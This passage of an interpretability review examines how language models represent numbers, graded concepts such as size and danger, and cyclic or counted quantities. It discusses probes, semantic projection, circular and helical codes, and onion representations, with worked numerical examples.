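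Cacioli attributes the logarithmic scale to small numbers being much more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77. A system that distinguishes most finely between the most common values would have an approximately logarithmic scale. Testing this explanation would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers.

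### Which accounts can be true together

The dispute between linear and logarithmic encoding is mostly a matter of terminology. Zhu et al. showed that a linear probe can recover a number's logarithm, which agrees with the logarithmic spacing reported by Cacioli and by AlQuabeh et al. Zhu et al. never tested a linear target, although Cacioli describes their study as favoring one over a logarithmic target.

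Digits and waves are also hard to tell apart with the existing probes. On a circle with period 100, each number is 3.6 degrees beyond the last. If the circle is turned back by 16.2 degrees, every number from 10 to 19 lies closest to the position for a tens digit of 1, every number from 20 to 29 lies closest to the position for 2, and so on. A probe for the tens digit would then score 100%, although the network stores no tens digit. By contrast, a network that stores digits would keep 11 and 12 at the same position on the tens circle and put 19 and 20 36 degrees apart, rather than separating both pairs by 3.6 degrees.

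A model can encode a number's rough size on a logarithmic scale alongside either a digit code or a wave code, as in a helix whose straight component is compressed. This combination explains the most results. The rough size would explain high R² values with errors of several percent, and the digits or waves would explain exact arithmetic and mistakes of exactly 10 or 100.

The stronger claims can't all be true. If models stored digits instead of values, as Levy and Geva suggest, it would be harder to explain why a push along one direction made 73% of answers larger. Kadlčík and colleagues say that their results contradict a linear encoding, but the results show only that one projection isn't precise enough to identify an integer. Cacioli reports no evidence of a periodic code, but this doesn't count against the wave probes because the analysis that might have found such a code didn't run.

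One way to distinguish these possibilities is to shift the activations for different numbers by the same amount along the size direction, then ask the model to compare each shifted number with a series of others. If a shift that makes 10 act like 20 also makes 500 act like 1000, the network uses a logarithmic scale. If it makes 500 act like 510, the scale is linear.

A second experiment would separate size from digits. A researcher could move the activation for 299 along the size direction to the value for 900, leave its digit circles unchanged, and prompt the model both to repeat the number and to judge whether it is larger than 500. If the model repeats 299 but answers that it is larger, it compares by size and copies by digit. If both answers stay the same, the size direction is readable but this task doesn't depend on it. The reverse edit would change the hundreds digit from 2 to 9 and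 keep the size fixed. Levy and Geva made similar digit edits, but they didn't hold the size fixed and tested only whether the model repeated the new number.

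## Graded and ordered concepts such as size and danger

Researchers can check a probe's reading of a number against the number's exact value, but they have no exact value to look up for how dangerous fencing is or how much bigger "gigantic" is than "enormous". For graded concepts like these, they usually compare projections with people's ratings on a sliding scale. The ratings are a good check on the order of items but a weaker check on the spacing between them, because each person decides how far apart to place items on the slider.

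### Semantic projection

Most of this work follows a method called semantic projection, which Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) describe in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They used GloVe, a set of static word vectors with 300 numbers per word. For each end of a scale they chose three words, then subtracted the average vector at one end from the average at the other:

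f = average(large, big, huge) − average(small, little, tiny)

The score of any other word w is its projection onto this difference:

score(w) = w · f / ‖f‖

Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, the "large" words average (7, 5), and the "small" words average (4, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the size direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Word | Vector | Projection on "large" minus "small" | Projection on "large" alone |
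|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| dog | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| horse | (2, 5) | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| whale | (1, 7) | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Subtracting the "small" vector from the "large" vector gives a direction that puts the animals in the right order. The "large" vector alone ranks the mouse as the largest, because much of that vector has nothing to do with size. The "small" vector shares some of this unrelated content, which the subtraction cancels.

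Grand and colleagues tested 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and size. For each pair, 25 people rated up to 50 nouns on a slider whose ends were labeled with the same words as the scale. The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, while the correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.94. Projections correlated with ratings at 0.94 for the gender of first names but at −0.15 for the cost of cities. Projections put 65% of pairs of nouns in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing.

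Using only one end of the scale lowered the median correlation to 0.06. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), the correlation was 0.18 with only the "more" end and 0 with only the "less" end. Projection onto the vector for "dangerous" alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, since most of the information comes from the contrast with "safe".

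### Human ratings and language model activations

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a word, and built each of 32 scales from ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the projections with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each of 360 words on each scale. Correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 across scales, and were slightly higher in the smaller model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that models' input embeddings already contain similar scales.

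Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, using the 52 sets of ratings from Grand and colleagues. They built each scale from the two most extreme members of a category, so the size scale for animals was the activation for "whale" minus the activation for "ant". With a Llama 3 model of 70 billion parameters, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 sets and higher than GloVe's for most of them. Leaving out the two extremes lowered the median only to 0.795, so the extremes don't account for the high correlation.

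This result is hard to interpret because the prompt gave the model the two extremes as examples and asked it to rate each further animal. The activation could therefore contain the rating that the model was about to give. If so, "whale" minus "ant" points from low ratings to high ratings rather than from small animals to large ones. One could test this by projecting activations from danger ratings onto the size scale. If the projections rank the animals by danger, the scale measures the rating. The prompts that Kozlowski and Boutyline used to collect activations didn't ask for ratings, so their lower correlations are better evidence that models place words along such scales without being asked to.

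### Fitting order and fitting spacing

Researchers who have ratings can also fit the direction to them instead of building it from antonyms. Ordinary linear regression asks for the right spacing as well as the right order. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025) asked only for order, in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, a study of English verbs. Their ranking loss takes pairs of words in which people rated b higher than a, and adds up

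max(0, d − y_b + y_a)

where y_a and y_b are the projections and d is a margin. A pair adds nothing to the loss once b is ahead of a by at least d, however far ahead it is.

The two kinds of loss can prefer different directions. In this invented example, d is 10.

| | Human rating | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| dog | 30 | 70 | 52 |
| horse | 55 | 85 | 50 |
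| whale | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error | | 2,500 | 509 |
| Ranking loss | | 0 | 12 |

Direction B has the smaller squared error even though it ranks the dog above the horse. Direction A places the dog and the horse too close to the whale, but its ranking loss is zero. A low ranking loss is therefore no evidence that equal steps in the projection correspond to equal steps in size.

On the ratings from Grand and colleagues, a method using only antonyms ordered 62.9% of pairs of new words correctly. An earlier method that fits the ratings themselves, with some guidance from antonyms, reached 70.1%, and the ranking loss reached 70.3% without antonyms. The last two figures are practically the same, so fitting the spacing of the ratings did not make the order less accurate. Neu and colleagues scored only the order, because too few words remained after training to calculate useful correlations,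 so the comparison can't show whether the spacing was right.

### A line learned from neighbors

A network can also develop an ordered direction when its training data contain no amounts. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary symbols with a hidden order. The training data compared only neighbors in that order, so they included the fact that the third symbol comes before the fourth but no comparison of the third with the ninth. Singh then tested the model on all the other pairs.

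The model learned the neighboring pairs almost at once and the distant pairs later. As it improved on the distant pairs, the symbols' vectors moved close to a single line. With 15 symbols, their positions along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks. The model was also more confident when comparing symbols that were farther apart. People who learn an ordered list from neighboring pairs show the same pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. In this network, a projection gives a symbol's rank, and the difference between two projections gives the model's confidence in the comparison.

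Singh explains the line with a short proof. Suppose the model compares symbols by their projections sᵢ = w · hᵢ, where hᵢ is the vector for symbol i and w is a fixed direction of length 1. Training requires each symbol to be ahead of the previous one by at least some margin γ:

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Training also includes weight decay, which favors short vectors. By Pythagoras, the squared length of hᵢ is sᵢ² plus the squared length of its component perpendicular to w. That component adds length without helping with any comparison, so in the best solution it is zero and all the symbols lie on one line. The sum of the sᵢ² is then smallest when every gap is γ and the positions are centered on zero. With five symbols and γ = 1, the positions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

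In the trained networks, the gaps were wider at the ends than in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end symbols having only one neighbor, but in the proof the gaps are equal regardless of how many neighbors a symbol has. A more likely reason is that the real training loss has no fixed margin and keeps falling slightly as a gap widens, so each gap grows until the penalty for extra length outweighs the benefit of extra confidence. For the five positions above, widening an inner gap adds 1.5 times as much penalty as widening an end gap, because it pushes more symbols away from zero.

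The spacing therefore came from how the network trained, since every neighboring pair was one step apart in the data and no symbol had more or less of anything. If the adjectives at the ends of a scale are far apart in a language model, the same effect of training could be the cause, and the model needn't treat those adjectives as especially extreme.

The line was also temporary, and it declined along with the accuracy on distant pairs as training continued. Singh measured everything when that accuracy peaked, which is the most favorable moment. Runs without weight decay never formed a line.

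### Sizes, digits and months in one language model

Singh looked for similar lines in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The model processed each word on its own. According to the paper's summary, the size adjectives have the cleanest order, followed by the digits and then the months, but another passage puts the digits first, with a correlation of about 0.81 between rank and position along the second principal component. The words for small sizes lie at one end of the size scale, with "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other.

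The digit 0 lies far from the other digits along the first component, perhaps because people use zero differently. The order of 1 to 9 appears only on a lower component. The outlying 0 also made the linear probes for digits less accurate, and their R² on held-out items fell below zero in some middle layers.

For the months, the correlation was only 0.41. Since December is next to January, the months form a loop, which doesn't fit on a line. A correlation of 0.41 may not even be evidence of a weak linear order, because Singh looked for order in the first three components, and the best of three random orderings of twelve items has a correlation of about 0.4 on average.

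The probes for the three sets pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with cosines below 0.2 in every layer. Singh concludes that the model has no general direction for "further along in an order". The low cosines are weak evidence for this, because each probe was fitted to only about ten items. As with Cacioli's magnitude probe, many directions would have fitted equally well, including ones that miss a component the sets share. A more informative test would be to fit a probe to the size adjectives and see whether it also orders the digits.

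### Problem difficulty

Difficulty has better labels than most graded concepts, because statisticians can estimate a continuous difficulty score for each problem from records of who solved which problems. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict such scores from the activations of 60 models just before they answered. The table gives the highest rank correlation on held-out problems across all models, layers and token positions.

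| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics competitions | Human results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming contests | Human results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K school mathematics | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Since these probes were trained on problems of every difficulty level, the results cover the middle of the scale as well as the ends. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But no set of problems had both human and model difficulty scores, so the gap could also come from differences between the sets. School problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank.

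The probes could also be using properties that correlate with difficulty, such as a problem's topic or length. When the researchers steered a small mathematics model toward "easy", its accuracy rose, but it also wrote shorter answers and more computer code, so the direction seems to affect more than difficulty. The direction may also be hard to find without labels. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a linear regression to human difficulty scores, and finds that the direction isn't clearly visible when the activations are reduced to a few dimensions. Singh's search through three principal components could miss such a direction.

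### Word frequency

A scale can pick up the many differences between common and rare words. "Small" and "little" are much more common than "gigantic", so a direction that tracked only how rare a word is would put many size adjectives in roughly the right order. Grand and colleagues used the most frequent nouns in each category, which narrows the range of frequencies but doesn't make them equal.

A partial correlation shows how much of a result frequency could explain. If r is the correlation between projections and ratings, and frequency has correlations a and b with the two of them, the correlation that remains at equal frequency is

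(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If frequency has a correlation of 0.4 with both the projections and the ratings, controlling for it lowers the correlation between them from 0.47 to 0.37. To explain all of the 0.47, frequency would need a correlation of almost 0.7 with both. That seems unlikely to hold generally across 52 different scales, but it could easily happen on a few of them, or with a dozen adjectives.

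### Positive and negative tone

Tone is a more serious problem. For danger, Grand and colleagues used the words "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" at one end and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" at the other. These words also differ in how pleasant they are, so a projection onto their difference could rank a funeral as more dangerous than a ski jump.

In Llama, such overlaps are large. If the 32 scales that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied had all been perpendicular, any three dimensions could have accounted for only about 9% of the variation among them. The first three principal components accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. The first component corresponds closely to good versus bad, and is the nearest thing in this work to a graded scale of sentiment. When the researchers pushed a word's activation along one scale, the models' judgments of that word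 on other scales also shifted, in proportion to the cosine between the scales.

A simple check is to remove the good–bad direction g from the danger direction f, where both have length 1:

f′ = f − (f · g)g

If f′ still ranks things by danger, tone isn't the whole explanation. A failure to rank them would be harder to interpret, because removing tone can also remove some of the model's information about danger, much as subtracting each country's average removed real information about latitude. People tend to think of dangerous things as bad, so their own ratings show almost the same overlaps as the activations.

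Comparing two scales on the same words also helps show whether each measures its intended concept or just good or bad tone. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in danger, so a single good–bad direction can't produce both rankings. The more such cases a scale gets right, the less likely it is to be measuring only tone.

The words that define a scale can also bring in other content. To build a scale for how deliberate a verb's action is, Neu and colleagues kept the words that best predicted how people use verbs in sentences. They kept "think", "you", "he", "she" and "causally" for the positive end, while "intentional" and "volition" did not help. The scale may therefore partly measure whether a verb usually has a person as its subject.

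### Middle cases

A direction computed only from the two ends of a scale can't show where the middle should fall. "Large" minus "small" would be the same whether the network placed "medium" halfway between them, right next to "small", or far off the line through them.

Projections onto political directions are often ambiguous in the middle of the scale. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier probing work as evidence that political perspective follows approximately linear directions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns its political directions from contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements. Even if such a direction separates the two sides perfectly, a projection halfway between them could come from a moderate opinion, a text that combines a left-wing view on taxes with a right-wing view on immigration,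 or a text unrelated to politics. To tell these apart, researchers need texts with known positions in the middle and texts unrelated to politics.

The scale itself may also change. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) asks models to adopt a liberal or a conservative point of view and builds new scales from antonyms under each one. If the projection of "tax" differs between the two, the model's representation of either "tax" or the antonyms that define the scale has changed.

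Human ratings partly test whether projections correctly order nouns in the middle of a scale. Grand and colleagues took the 32 scales with significant results and removed the ten most extreme nouns from each. The median correlation between projections and ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the share of pairs in the right order fell from 73% to 66%. The raters also agreed with each other less about the remaining nouns, and the researchers found no significant difference between this decline and the decline in agreement between projections and ratings. So the scales order some of the middle cases correctly, but not very reliably.

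Even when projections order the middle of the scale correctly, they could be measuring either size or association with bigness. Text about whales often mentions how big they are, so "whale" could have a high projection because of that association. A basking shark is larger than an elephant, but people write much less about its size, so "elephant" should have the higher projection if projections measure association, and "basking shark" should if they measure size. Average ratings of familiar nouns rarely separate these possibilities, because the best-known examples of large animals are mostly very large.

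## Quantities stored on curves or in orders of magnitude

A scale for size or danger orders items along a straight line, which suits questions such as whether a whale is larger than a horse. A straight line works badly for tasks that depend on whether a quantity is close to a particular value.

### Why a straight line can't peak in the middle

Suppose a network counts the characters in a line of text and has to detect a count of exactly 50. If it stores the count along one direction, every linear readout has the form a × count + b. Such a readout rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as the count grows, so it can't peak at 50.

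When counts lie on a circle, the projection onto a direction can be largest at a middle count. If the character counts from 0 to 99 are placed 3.6 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, starting at 0 degrees, then 50 sits at θ₅₀ = 180 degrees. The projection of a count at angle θ onto the direction that points to 50 is cos(θ − θ₅₀), which is 1 at 50 and lower at every other count. The peak is wide, since the projection at 45 is still 0.95. Adding a second circle, which repeats every 20 characters, makes the peak narrower.

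| Count | Straight line | Circle with period 100 | Circle with period 20 | Average of the circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The cost is a smaller second peak near 30, where the faster wave comes round again.

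A network could also build a peak from a straight line with an MLP whose neurons compute r(x), which is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. For example, r(n − 49) − 2r(n − 50) + r(n − 51) is 1 at n = 50 and 0 at every other whole number. But this takes three neurons for each value to be detected, while a circle needs only a different direction for each value.

### Circles for days and months

A circle takes up two dimensions, but it counts as one feature under the definition that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds with one coordinate per breed, which are never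 active together. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, aren't independent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0, however the axes are rotated.

Real activations don't meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to splitting. They then used the directions in SAE dictionaries to search for features that don't split. An SAE uses only a few directions at a time, so it tends to represent a circle with many similar directions, each covering a short arc. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. In all three, the values appeared in circular order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

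The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is an "intensity" direction, and the circle's radius grows along it, so the shape is closer to a cone. The angle around the cone gives the day, and the distance from the tip gives the intensity, which matches Olah's account of rays. Engels and colleagues didn't test what this intensity measures.

The researchers tested the angle in Mistral 7B, which correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. They moved the activation of the day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle is enough to supply the day. But averaging the rest also removed any other copy of the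 day, so the test doesn't show that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

A probe trained on labeled days might arrange seven unrelated day features into a circle, much as a probe can construct latitude from country labels. The plane that the SAE search found without labels helps answer this objection. At layer 8, moving activations around a circle in that plane put the intended answer ahead of the original by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the labels.

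In another experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2, where the original circle has radius 1. They concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. But they recorded only the top answer at each point, so the results don't show whether a larger radius made the model more confident.

The model may store a month on the circle but do the arithmetic elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, not by turning halfway around a twelve-month circle. It does the addition with the same base-10 mechanism that it uses for ordinary sums. This is compatible with the interventions, since changing the stored month changes the sum however the model adds.

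### A curve for character counts

The clearest example of a curved code comes from a task that requires detecting particular amounts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Tokens don't come with their lengths in characters, so the model has to learn those lengths, add up the ones since the last newline, and work out whether the next word fits.

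The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of the variance among them. A linear probe still predicts the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. A probe can combine the six dimensions into a nearly straight scale, just as adding faster waves evened out the spacing on Karkada and colleagues' timeline, so the high R² doesn't show that the activations lie along a straight line.

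Ten features in a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE's, cover the curve, each active over a range of counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so both are active at 50. For most counts, two features are active, and the relative sizes of their activations locate the count between them. A single feature's activation isn't enough to determine the count, because it rises and then falls as the line gets longer, so the same value occurs on both sides of the peak.

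Gurnee and colleagues argue that storing character counts along a straight line would give poor resolution. Fitting 150 counts on one ray requires either very long vectors or very small steps, and normalization makes long vectors less useful. Suppose each character adds 1 to the projection, and the rest of the activation has length 10. Going from 1 to 2 characters turns the activation by 5.6 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.03 degrees. On a curve, all the activations can have similar lengths while neighboring counts stay distinguishable.

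### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the previous line's width on a similar curve, in the activation of the newline token. It uses attention heads to compare the two numbers. A head multiplies the current activation and each earlier one by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The higher the dot product, the more attention the earlier token gets.

If the count and the width were each stored along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product, which has no peak where the two nearly match. A head can produce such a peak when they are stored on circles, by rotating one of them by a fixed angle. Suppose each character takes up 1.8 degrees and the head rotates the count forward by 5 characters. The score is then cos(1.8° × (width − count − 5)), which peaks when the count is 5 less than the width.

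| Count | Width | Score with straight lines | Score with circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 100 | 9,500 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 100 | 4,500 | 0.00 |

The circular score detects that 5 characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the model's more complicated curves. The vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25 before a head's matrices act on them, and close to 1 afterward when the count is slightly below the width. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model resolves the ambiguity by combining several heads with different offsets.

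The model's last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Its codes for these two quantities are only moderately curved and lie in perpendicular subspaces. The task is to tell which quantity is larger over a range of about 15 characters, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers took one early layer and deleted the dimensions that contain the curve. This substantially increased the loss only where the next token was a newline. They also used a prompt with 50-character lines that stops 42 characters into a line, where the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. Within the six dimensions only, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

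### Whether length measures confidence

In a footnote, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, for an activation projected into the six-dimensional subspace, the nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count and the length of the projection gives the model's confidence in that estimate.

They tested the first part but not the second. Their interventions replaced the average for one count with the average for another, which moves an activation along the curve but doesn't vary its length separately. They also say they didn't study how the model handles uncertainty about the count.

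The suggestion has some geometric support. Suppose a network gives equal weight to counts of 40 and 60 and writes half of each vector. On the circle with period 100, the two counts are at 144 and 216 degrees, so their average points toward 50 but has a length of 0.81 rather than 1. If the two possibilities are 25 and 75, the vectors cancel. A curve can therefore distinguish a confident estimate of 50 from uncertainty between 40 and 60, which a single projection can't do, as in the earlier example of birth years.

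But a projection could also be short because the count is irrelevant. In prose without fixed line lengths, the model might store an accurate count weakly. A first test would compare tokens with the same true count in similar fixed-width texts and check whether the model makes larger counting errors where the projection is shorter.

### Training a cleaner helix

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleaning up the noisy curve on which Llama-3.1-8B represents counts could improve its line breaks. At layer 5, the model's average activations for different counts follow a rough helix in three dimensions. Deleting these dimensions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random ones had little or no effect.

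The researchers added a small set of trainable weights and trained them in two ways. Task training rewarded the model for predicting newlines correctly. Geometric training ignored the output and pulled the layer-5 activations toward an ideal helix, on which a count v has the coordinates

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

where T is the number of characters in one full turn. The table gives the fit to the ideal helix and the average distance, in characters, between the model's line break and the correct width.

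| Model | Fit to ideal helix (R²) | Line-breaking error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| After task training | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| After geometric training | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Geometric training nearly halved the error, although its objective didn't score newline predictions. This is good evidence that the helix is related to line breaking. But the cleanest helix didn't produce the smallest error, and task training cut the error by two thirds while barely changing the helix fit.

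Todd and colleagues then copied the helix coordinates from each trained model into the original. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters in both cases. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes that training on the helix also made elsewhere in the network. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement.

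The results were similar for adding months, where the researchers trained the base-10 circles that Feucht and colleagues identified. Geometric training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Position on a curve can affect a model's answer without being the main source of its mistakes.

### Distance along a curve

An ideal helix assumes that every character moves the activation by the same amount. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) allows for uneven spacing by defining a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For years, the set is an interval and the distance is the difference. For dates, the set is a circle, so December 31 is one day from January 1. A feature that can only be present or absent, such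 as floppy ears, has a single value.

In their account, a feature contributes ρv to the activation. The vector v has length 1, and its direction encodes the value, much as each year had its own angle in the earlier example. The number ρ is zero or positive and denotes the feature's presence.

The length of the curve in activation space between two values is then proportional to the distance between the values, given one assumption about nearby values. The cosine between their vectors must depend only on the distance d between them, falling roughly as 1 − kd² for some constant k. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, which here is about 2kd². A small step along the curve therefore has a length of about √(2k) × d, and adding up many small steps gives the same proportionality over longer distances.

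This holds for distance along the curve but not for straight-line distance. If the dates in the year lie on a circle of radius 1, dates three months apart are 1.57 apart along the circle and 1.41 apart in a straight line. Dates six months apart are 3.14 apart along the circle and 2 apart in a straight line, so doubling the gap doubles the distance along the circle but increases the straight-line distance by only 41%.

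Modell and colleagues examined GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances around a circle.

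The logarithm was tried after equal spacing had failed, so it still needs testing on other models. Some scale will always fit a single unbroken curve, because one can label each point with its distance from the start, so the interesting result is that a formula as simple as the logarithm works.

The experiments don't test whether ρ measures presence. The researchers rescaled the activations for years to length 1 before measuring anything, and the OpenAI model's vectors already have length 1, so the size that their definition gives meaning to is lost.

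### Size as a place in a sequence

In the codes so far, the angle stores the value, which leaves the magnitude free to encode presence or confidence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, so the whole sequence has to fit into that vector. The smallest networks use a token's direction to store which token it is and its magnitude to store its position in the sequence. The researchers call this an "onion representation".

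Take three tokens with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). Suppose the network stores the first token at size 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence B, A, C gives

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1)

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token whose direction gives the largest projection, then subtracts that direction at the appropriate size.

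| State | Projection on A | Projection on B | Projection on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 1 | −0.09 | B |
| (0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | A |
| (−0.01, 0) | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | C |

No single direction can show whether the second token is A or B. If a direction u gives a higher reading when the second token is A than when it is B, with the other tokens unchanged, then u must have a larger dot product with A than with B. But the first token counts ten times as much as the second, so u also gives a higher reading for A, B, C than for B, A, C, even though the second token is B in the first sequence and A in the other. No cutoff along u can therefore work. Similarly, no cutoff on a decimal number can separate high second digits from low ones, since 20 is larger than 19 but has a smaller second digit.

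Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by editing the state and checking whether the network repeated the intended new sequence. In the first, each position has its own linear subspace. In the second, each pair of neighboring tokens has its own subspace. In the third, the network scales each token's vector according to its position, so the edit replaces one token's vector with another's at the scale for that position.

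| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 numbers seem to use onion representations, and the largest ones use separate subspaces. Space is one likely reason, since a separate direction for each combination of the 30 possible tokens and nine positions would require 270 directions.

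The scaled edit also works in the large networks, so its success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The researchers think the edit can imitate how large networks write tokens into different subspaces one after another. The argument that the small networks use an onion code therefore depends on the linear edits failing. The method did find linear subspaces in equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous output as input, which makes it less likely that it missed them in the networks where the linear edits failed.

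The code may be messier than the example. The edit learned a separate scale for each number in the state, so a token's direction could also change somewhat with its position. Still, as the example predicts, probes that tried to decode the whole sequence at once failed on the small networks, even nonlinear ones, while a probe that removed one token at a time was 98% accurate.

In this code, the size of a projection does not encode presence, confidence or intensity. A researcher who read it as intensity would conclude that the first token was ten times as strong as the second, although the network stores one as definitely as the other.

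### Possible counterparts in transformers

Csordás and colleagues believe transformers could learn onion representations too, but they didn't test this. Normalization wouldn't prevent this, because it preserves the ratios between the stored sizes. But a transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, since its attention heads can look up each earlier token separately.

The closest evidence concerns how transformers store a token's position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines five attention heads that write position into the residual stream. The norm of what they write correlates only weakly with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value), and position follows a smooth curve in two dimensions. This is evidence against those heads encoding position by size. An onion code is a different arrangement,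 in which one activation would store several tokens at different sizes.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the size of a projection does encode part of the character count. The most important counting heads in the first layer each write along what looks like a single ray, by an amount that depends on the count. The rays point in different directions, so their sum forms a curve instead of stacking several values on top of each other.

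## Telling degree from certainty

The size of a projection rarely encodes a token's position in a sequence. For a concept such as warmth, it more likely encodes how warm the thing described is or how confident the network is that it is warm. Many probes output a probability, but that probability is about the labels in the probe's training data, so it doesn't show that size encodes the network's confidence. It can be close to 1 when the network is unsure, or when the thing described is barely warm.

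### What a classifier's probability measures

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on equal numbers of texts about hot things and cold things. Along the probe's direction, the projections of the hot texts form a bell curve around +1 and those of the cold texts form one around −1, both with a variance of 0.25. For a text with projection x, the best classifier compares the heights of the two curves at x. The logarithm of their ratio is the log-odds that the text comes from the hot group:

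log-odds = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 4x / 0.5 = 8x

A projection of 0.5 is only halfway from the neutral point to the hot mean, but its log-odds are 4, a probability of 0.98. If the variance were 1, the log-odds would be 2x, and the same projection would have log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73.

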